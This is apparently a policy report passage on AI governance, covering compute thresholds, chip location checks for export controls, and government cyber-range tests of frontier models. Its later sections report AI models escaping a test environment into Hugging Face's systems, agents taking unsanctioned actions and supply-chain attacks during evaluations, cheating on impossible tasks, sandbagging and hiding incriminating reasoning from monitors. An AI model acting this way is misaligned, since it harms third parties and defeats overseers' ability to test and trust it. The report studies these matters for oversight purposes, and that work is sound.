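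A model can also use more compute after training. It may solve a harder problem if it reasons for longer, or if it makes many attempts and keeps the best one. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 with enough extra computation at the time of use. These figures are illustrative, not measured. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), by Pistillo and Villalobos, cautions that the amount of training compute this extra computation can replace may vary with the task. The user also pays for the extra computation on every problem, so misusing a model this way on a large scale is expensive. But an attacker who needs to find only one serious flaw in a computer system may be willing to pay.

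The release of GPT-5 suggests that these worries are more than theoretical, since a regulator who ranked it against GPT-4.5 by training compute would have put the two models in the wrong order. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. In a later analysis, Epoch concluded that GPT-5, a more capable model released that August, took less. OpenAI had put more of its effort into the later stages of training, which teach a model to reason, and had applied them to a smaller model. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger runs, so the drop may have been temporary.

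The same estimates raise a problem for the American laws, because 6.4 × 10^25 is below their threshold of 10^26. Epoch considers its figure for GPT-4.5 imprecise, and if it is 2.2 times too low, the true figure is 1.4 × 10^26. But if the estimate is about right, two successive flagship models from a leading AI company fell below the threshold that California later adopted.

Some gaps come from the rules rather than the technology. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is about 1.27 × 10^25. A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify that model without taking on those duties, even though the modification alone would exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A modification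 this large would be unusual, and the Commission chose a high threshold for modifications to protect the many businesses that make small changes to existing models.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds accept most of these objections. Heim and Koessler want to use compute only to decide which models to examine. Closer tests, such as tests of hacking ability, would then determine what the developer has to do. On this view, it doesn't matter much if the threshold catches some harmless models, because the tests will clear them. Missing a dangerous model is worse, since it might never be tested. This is a reason to set the threshold low and to have another way of finding dangerous models that fall below it.

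Critics doubt that compute is reliable enough even for this. Ansari cites Hooker, who argues that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. Ansari thinks thresholds are still useful for a first screening. But he wants regulators to add controls on how companies run their models, because none of the threshold regimes he reviews counts the compute used to run a model.

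A compute threshold can be a useful filter without being accurate, as its defenders say. For now, most of the strongest models come from companies that use enormous amounts of computation, and a regulator with no filter would have to examine thousands of models or wait for something to go wrong. But how much the inaccuracy matters depends on what happens after a model crosses the threshold. In the EU, the developer takes on all the duties for systemic risk at once, including the closer testing, so the developer of a harmless model has to do much more than file a form.

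The alternatives have problems of their own:

- **Capability results** come closest to what regulators care about, but they arrive late and depend on how hard the testers try. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation would also have a reason not to try very hard.
- **Revenue** is easy to check and spares small companies. But a start-up with rich investors can train a very large model before it sells anything, and under California's law it would not have to publish a plan for catastrophic risks.
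- **The number of users** shows how far a fault could spread. It is unknown before release, and a model with a few hundred users could still help one of them build a weapon.
- **Effective compute** adjusts the raw count for improvements in training methods. If a new method is three times as efficient, 10^25 operations count as 3 × 10^25. Someone has to measure the improvement, however, and it may be large on one kind of task and small on another, so the adjustment brings back the disagreements that a simple count avoids.

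Most of these work better in combination with compute than as replacements. The EU already partly combines them, because the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. Its listed criteria include capability tests, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. This allows the EU to regulate dangerous models that the threshold misses, but someone has to notice them first. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* reported, from an internal note seen by the news service MLex, that the Commission had given work on systemic-risk criteria a low priority.

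### How many models cross the lines

Epoch searched the releases of leading developers, benchmark rankings and popular downloads for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It found 33, the newest from around mid-2025, and could not rule out another 22 that were probably below that threshold. It gave numerical estimates for 25 of the 33. Only two of those estimates are above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, a figure Epoch labels speculative.

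Both counts are almost certainly higher now. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, or anywhere from 10 to 80 depending on how investment develops. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028. A regulator that planned to examine a dozen models a year closely would need either a much larger staff or a higher threshold.

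One answer is to set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. In Epoch's middle scenario, 235 models have passed 10^26 by 2030, but only 11 notable models released that year use more than a tenth of the computation of the largest run. A relative threshold would keep the regulator's workload fairly steady. But a developer could not be sure in advance whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on what its rivals had trained. Models would also stop being regulated as larger models were trained, even if they were as dangerous as before.

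### Contesting and changing the EU's line

A developer whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model does not belong in the category. It sends its arguments with its notification, including actual or forecast benchmark results, and must show that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make a capable model safe, because it regards safeguards as part of the duties that come with the category. Those duties continue while the Commission decides. If it agrees with the developer, they end, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

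This procedure should become more useful as the training compute of frontier models rises further above the threshold. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP used about 2 per cent as much computation as Grok-3, and its developer can plausibly say that it is not among the most advanced. But if a hundred developers make this argument, the Commission will have to examine each model separately, which is the work the threshold was meant to avoid.

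The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26 and review it regularly. By Epoch's estimates, 23 of the 25 models, including GPT-4.5, would then have fallen below the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. Raising the threshold would make sense if the Commission were ready to designate capable models that fell below it. Otherwise, the change would exempt some of the most capable models along with the harmless ones.

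The threshold now has practical consequences. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Later that month it sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent a second set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, which are also required for models below 10^25.

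Unreleased models may escape the EU's rules however much computation their training uses. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, calls this a structural gap. It cites an incident in summer 2026 in which OpenAI models under internal test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The gap may be narrower than the commentary suggests, because the Commission also treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a product it sells. A purely experimental model would still fall outside the rules, so its developer would have no duty under them to tell the Commission, even if it knew months in advance that the model would pass 10^25 operations.

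## Checking where AI chips are

Compute thresholds depend on what developers report about their own training runs. The United States also tries to control the chips that make large runs possible by requiring a licence to export the most advanced ones to countries such as China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces these controls, therefore needs to know whether an exported chip is still at the location stated on its licence. If the chip has moved, BIS can open an investigation, refuse later licences or add the buyer to its Entity List, which restricts what others may sell to listed companies.

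### Documents and site visits

Without a technical tool, BIS has to rely on documents and visits. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that an auditor can trace a chip by comparing its licence with the invoice, the carrier's tracking data and the buyer's warehouse records. But smugglers can forge documents, and chips are hard to trace once a distributor sells them to one of the many small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the companies that build servers from its chips are not liable for what a reseller does unless they knew it planned to divert the chips.

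Inspectors can also visit a data centre and check serial numbers. This gives stronger evidence but takes a lot of staff time, and it can still fail. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas with the right labels and serial numbers after the real servers had gone to China.

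In other cases BIS had suspicions but was slow to act. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents investigated the company for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. It added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Location readings might have shortened the investigation, but they would not have determined which department handled the case or how quickly it acted.

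Nobody knows how many chips smugglers move. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated 100,000 in one year, with a range from tens of thousands to a million. A *Financial Times* investigation found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The official figures that Lau and colleagues report cover only licensed sales. By May 2026, the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

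### A limit set by the speed of light

The leading technical proposal uses the time a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip.
4. The server measures the round-trip time and calculates how far away the chip could be.

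The signal has to travel both ways, so

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in fibre-optic cable. If the round trip takes 1 millisecond, the chip is at most 150 km away, or about 100 km if the signal went through fibre. If it takes 10 milliseconds, the limits are 1,500 km and about 1,000 km. Each measurement therefore places the chip inside a circle around the landmark.

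*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank where Grunewald works, gives an example with a landmark in Osaka. A signal from a chip in a Tokyo data centre takes 4.665 milliseconds to arrive. At the speed of light in fibre, that puts the chip within 933 km of the landmark, which rules out China. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 4,848 km. That chip could be in Japan or China, so BIS would have a reason to investigate.

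A smuggler can easily delay a chip's reply, but a delay only widens the circle where the chip could be and makes the chip look more suspicious. Making a distant chip look close would require a faster reply, and no signal can travel faster than light. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so a round trip between them takes at least about 9 milliseconds.

Ordinary internet traffic is much slower than this limit, which makes honest chips hard to clear. By IAPS's figures, a packet might travel 11,050 km between Moscow and New York, which are 7,500 km apart. Messages from Seoul take about as long to reach Shanghai as Bratislava, which is nine times as far away. If a regulator assumed that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, which nobody can beat, the circle for the Tokyo chip would grow to 1,400 km and include Shanghai. After trying this stricter test with real measurements, IAPS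 thinks honest chips might fail it more than half the time.

Suppose that buyers have diverted 1,000 of 100,000 exported chips, and that the test flags all of them but also flags half of the honest chips. BIS would have 1,000 real alarms and 49,500 false ones, so about 2 per cent of the alarms would be real. Assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in fibre would reduce the false alarms, but a smuggler with unusually fast connections could then make a chip look closer than it is. Putting landmarks near the data centres is a better solution, especially near borders, because shorter distances lead to smaller errors. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests combining measurements from several landmarks and adding other network checks where a regulator needs unusually high accuracy.

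### What the check depends on

A successful check shows that something holding the chip's key answered from inside the circle, but not who is using the chip or for what. A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and the chip will still pass every location check. The Commerce Department issued a separate rule on this kind of remote access in November 2026.

The check also works only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network. This is a serious gap, because Transformer reports that smugglers usually divert chips in transit, and a diverted chip may never reply to a landmark. BIS could treat a missing reply as a warning sign, but to tell a smuggled chip from one in a warehouse, it would need a register of chips and a deadline for each one's first reply.

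The system has three main technical dependencies. The first is each chip's secret key, which Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* might be extracted by someone with physical access to the chip. They propose identifying chips by small differences in their hardware instead, and their method recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. The second is the landmark network, which needs good coverage and protection from attackers who might falsify its measurements. The third is firmware, the low-level software on the chip, which the manufacturer would have to update. IAPS thinks the security features on existing Nvidia and AMD chips could probably support the check without new hardware.

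IAPS expects these weaknesses to matter less against companies that fear getting caught than against governments that don't. It compares the check to a spam filter, which is useful even though a determined sender can get past it. The comparison is reasonable if BIS uses the readings to decide which sites to visit, but the readings would be a poor basis for assuring another government that no chips had moved.

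Avellar and Grunewald also suggest a simpler method that does not depend on keys or internet routes. BIS would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. If a buyer had diverted a tenth of a large shipment and BIS asked for 30 chips, the buyer would have about a 4 per cent chance (0.9^30) of still having all 30. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake. The burden on data centres would be small, since they already replace faulty chips. One American centre with 1,056 chips replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year.

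### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. By November the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill, though The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that in early December the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the final version. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

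The Act would not necessarily require anyone to measure delays. The committee's version gives Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the definition also includes "periodic on-site audits", so Commerce could require these instead of location technology. Rehman worries that owners could prepare for regular visits by moving chips. The Super Micro case suggests this concern is realistic, but Commerce could largely address it by making the visits unannounced.

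Nvidia has changed its public position on chip tracking more than it has changed its technology. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

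### What Nvidia has built

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence could already do part of the job. Data-centre operators install this free software to monitor their chips, and it sends the data to a service that Nvidia runs. It was optional when Nvidia introduced it in 2025, but Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive testified to Congress, that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States would have to use it. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

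The terms leave many details unspecified. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers that refuse. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says Nvidia has given no start date and has not explained how it will establish location during audits. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia has been developing a way to do this using communication delays between chips and its own servers. Fleet Intelligence can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only on Nvidia's two newest generations, which do not include the H100.

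Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. This figure shows how widely customers have installed it, but not whether it has ever found a diverted chip. Nvidia would also be checking its own customers with its own software and servers, so BIS would need some way to test the results itself, such as by visiting a random sample of sites that had passed.

Researchers have built a basic prototype of delay-based checking for the H100. Transformer reports that it used servers from Google's cloud service, so a full system might not need many new servers. IAPS first estimated that setting up a system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. Its later estimate was under $1 million for the firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. Even the higher server figure is only $12.50 per chip a year if the system covers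 a million chips. Investigating false alarms could easily cost more than running the servers.

### Objections from industry and from China

Owners may object that a tracking system exposes information about their business. IAPS replies that a delay measurement gives only an approximate location and reveals nothing about the data on the chip. This is a good defence of the basic method but a weaker one of Fleet Intelligence, which also collects data on how customers use their chips. A regulator that only wanted to locate chips would not need that usage data.

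The security objection is that any new channel into a chip could help an attacker. After Chinese authorities questioned the safety of its chips in 2025, Nvidia denied that they contained backdoors (hidden ways in) or kill switches (ways to turn them off remotely). Transformer points out that location checks need neither. But IAPS itself discusses "region locking", which would disable a chip that could not prove where it was. Foreign buyers therefore have some reason to worry that location checks would lead to remote control, even though the Chip Security Act does not require remote control.

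Nvidia's commercial worry is that foreign customers will stop trusting American chips and buy from a Chinese rival such as Huawei. This risk is limited for now because the rivals make fewer chips, and of lower quality. Supporters also argue that location checks could help exports, because a government that can verify individual chips has less need to restrict whole countries. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments to Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Buyers there might well prefer a location check to losing access.

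Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that location checks are useful only if the US government wants to keep advanced chips from China, and he doubts that it will for much longer. The licences for nearly 880,000 chips support his doubt, but the new restrictions of November 2026 are evidence against it.

### Proving what a chip computes

A more ambitious idea is to have chips prove what they are computing, which could give regulators an independent check on the training compute that developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, and "requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype.

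| Mechanism | What it would establish | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Which chips are in a building | Currently deployable |
| Location check in software | How far a chip can be from a landmark | Near-term |
| Location check in tamper-resistant hardware | The same, against a stronger attacker | Requires R&D |
| Compute metering | How many operations a chip has performed | Requires R&D |
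| Workload attestation | Whether a chip ran the stated program | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training | Whether a stated training process produced a model | Requires R&D |
| Multiparty control | Whether every required party approved a training run | Speculative |

These ratings are one researcher's reading of the literature, and others disagree about timing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also rates location checks as highly feasible but expects them to take two to four years, while Avellar and Grunewald think about one year is enough. The estimates may differ because a treaty between rival governments needs a system that can resist a government.

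A chip's location is easier to establish than its computation, because the server needs only a signature and a clock. To measure computation, a regulator needs a trustworthy record of what happens inside the chip. The H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, and an owner might be able to tamper with them. In workload attestation, a chip runs a program in a protected area and signs a statement about the program. As of April 2026 this worked on only one chip at a time, but developers train frontier models on hundreds or thousands. In proof of training, a developer would save copies of the model during training, and a verifier would repeat some of the steps and check whether the results matched. Researchers have not yet developed a version that is both secure and efficient.

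New hardware also takes years to spread. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop metering, which would then take another four years to become widespread. On that estimate, if development started at the end of 2026, metering would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

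## Government tests of hacking ability before release

Regulators can't determine what a model can do just from how much computation went into it and where the chips are. Governments have begun to test models' abilities directly, notably hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the hacking ability of AI models since 2023, often with access before launch. On 1 December 2026, it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated network it had built, the first time it used that network.

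### How a cyber range works

AISI's simpler tests are short tasks in which a model has to find a weakness in one system and exploit it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 95 of these tasks, at four levels of difficulty. Each tests a narrow skill, while a real attack can take dozens of steps across many machines.

A cyber range tests whether a model can combine these skills. AISI describes its ranges as simulated networks in which experts have set up a chain of weaknesses. The model starts with access to the network, like an attacker who has already broken in, and has to exploit each weakness in turn without human help.

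The range AISI has used most is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company. It has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that they would take a human 20 hours. A model can use up to 100 million tokens in one run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps form nine milestones and that a run's score rises as the model reaches each one. AISI reports the average number of steps completed and the number of runs that reached the end. Both figures are useful because a model that always stopped at step 16 would have the same average as one that finished half its runs and completed no steps in the rest.

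Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish all 32 steps. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it finished 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

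A few weeks later, AISI tested a version of Mythos Preview saved later in the model's development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary office network and never completed the range, so AISI could not tell how well it would have handled the industrial part.

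AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no planted route to the target. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design and did not find a complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

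| Model | Range | Reported | Runs finished | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
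| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | December 2026 | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | December 2026 | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

AISI initially reported 2 completions in 10 attempts for GPT-5.5. An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed Zero Energy every time.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median run of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A test that both models always pass can no longer rank them by success rate, but it can still show that an attack is getting cheaper.

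### What ten runs can show

The intervals in the table show how much uncertainty such small samples leave. If a model finishes a share *p* of *n* runs, the Wilson interval for its true success rate is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95 per cent of the time. For 3 completions in 10, *p* is 0.3 and the interval runs from 11 to 60 per cent. For 6 in 10, it runs from 31 to 83 per cent. The more familiar formula, *p* ± z√(*p*(1 − *p*)/n), is unreliable when *p* is near 0 or 1. It would put GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate at exactly 100 per cent, although twelve runs can't rule out failure.

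Ten runs per model are therefore too few to rank two models reliably when both succeed some of the time. The later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs, and the first version in three. But if the two versions were equally good, chance alone would split those nine successes at least that unevenly about 37 per cent of the time. The later version's success on Cooling Tower is further evidence that it had improved.

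More runs would narrow the interval, which is 22 to 40 per cent for 30 completions in 100 runs. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 100 runs would cost about $16,800, which a government can afford. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that continues a test where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise enough. Some government results already include intervals. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives 95 per cent intervals for its results on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

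However many runs AISI does, the interval reflects only chance variation between runs on one simulated network, not the differences between that network and others. In May, AISI had only two ranges. Another 90 runs of The Last Ones would make the estimate for that range more precise, but a third range might be more useful to a decision-maker.

For some decisions, one completion is enough, because a model that finishes a range once can do it, and an attacker can try again. Even if Mythos Preview's true success rate were only 11 per cent, the bottom of its interval, an attacker who ran it ten times would have about a 69 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.89^10). A company deciding whether to offer such a model to everyone would probably make the same decision at 11 per cent as at 60 per cent.

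The calculation assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. On a real network, a failed attempt may set off an alarm, and the defenders may then fix the vulnerability. But an attacker who doesn't care which company gets hurt can try each company once.

A model that fails all ten runs may still be able to finish a cyber range, since a model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time would fail all ten about 35 per cent of the time.

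### Targets without defenders

The Last Ones has no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded from Mythos Preview's results only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

Zero Energy partly addresses this objection. It has automated protection on its machines, encrypted or signed internal traffic and a separate workstation for administrators. But it still has no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. AISI also had to switch off one of Windows' main password protections because it did not work well in the simulation. The network is small, with no cloud services or real users, which AISI acknowledges is unusual for a company today.

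A router was also misconfigured, which let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to protect, although the models still had no passwords. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will fix this and test models from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. Until then, the results are better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can break into one.

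Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, agrees that the results do not show that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. This is a strong reply, because attackers choose their victims and many will choose poorly defended ones.

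The larger gap in these tests is detection. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests should include active defenders, and a private result from the security firm Irregular suggests that this would make a difference. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) scores two OpenAI models on avoiding detection, giving GPT-6 Astra 52 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 per cent. Astra is much better at breaking in but, on this evidence, no better at hiding, so a range with alert defenders might show a smaller difference between the two models.

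### How hard the testers try

AISI's results are lower bounds. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects a larger budget would have taken it further. Better supporting software or a human adviser might also improve the results, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a skilled human attacker.

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its short tasks so that it can compare new models with old ones. Within that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and without the limit it also solved the sixth on every attempt. AISI uses these tasks to estimate how quickly models are becoming able to complete longer tasks, but the best models it has tested can now solve nearly all of them.

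A pre-release test can also miss improvements a developer makes after the test but before launch. For example, a government that tested only the first version of Mythos Preview would have missed the later version's gains.

Limited testing effort is mainly a problem when AISI finds no dangerous abilities. If it finds one, the company already has a reason to add safeguards, and more testing would only strengthen that reason.

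### Tests with the safeguards off

AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI trains the public versions to refuse harmful requests and adds filters and monitoring, so the results overstate what an ordinary customer could do. They are closer to what someone could do after getting around the safeguards or stealing the model.

To judge the risk to the public, a decision-maker also has to know how well the safeguards work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a high refusal rate alone is weak protection against a persistent attacker. If an attacker made 20 such attempts, each with an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 83 per cent of the time. This figure overstates the danger because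 the filters and monitoring may catch what the model does not refuse, and because repeated attempts give OpenAI more chances to notice.

Testing without safeguards has its own dangers. AISI used to give models access to the open internet, because a real attacker would have it. Unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 led staff to discover the unsanctioned actions by AI agents that Schwab and colleagues counted, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of its work, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It ran Zero Energy without internet access, which is safer but may understate the models' ability, since real attackers can use the internet.

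### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in use. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warning that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching.

The main worry in a test of ability is sandbagging, where a model does worse on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when OpenAI instructed it to. This does not show that Astra sandbags unprompted. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks for long-term goals.

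OpenAI also looks for "verbalized metagaming", where a model reasons in writing about how someone will grade or monitor it. This method misses any reasoning the model does not write down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If OpenAI found less verbalized metagaming in a later model, the model might be less aware of tests or might only be writing about them less.

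Test recognition is a smaller problem for AISI's successful runs than for its failed ones, because a model can hide some of its hacking ability but can't finish Zero Energy by pretending to have more. Models do sometimes exploit accidental clues. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, early versions of Astra worked out from the name of a software setting that each question had only one right answer, which contributed to OpenAI retiring the test. A range is harder to solve this way because the model has to obtain a specific secret from deep inside the network.

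The problem is worse for tests of how a model tends to behave, because a model that recognises the test can behave well for its duration. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56 per cent of these tests, and Astra never did. But on 28 September AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two tests used different situations, which may fully explain the different results, but Astra may also have recognised OpenAI's test. OpenAI cautions that an absence of failures does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

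### Which decisions used the results

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its written policy on dangerous capabilities, assigns models to levels that trigger safeguards. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026. The level above, "Critical", applies if a model meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help.
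- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, citing its own tests and expert assessments. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also watched Astra find previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turn them into working attacks.

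Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. When it released the model on 3 September, it also limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more people working on cyber defence.

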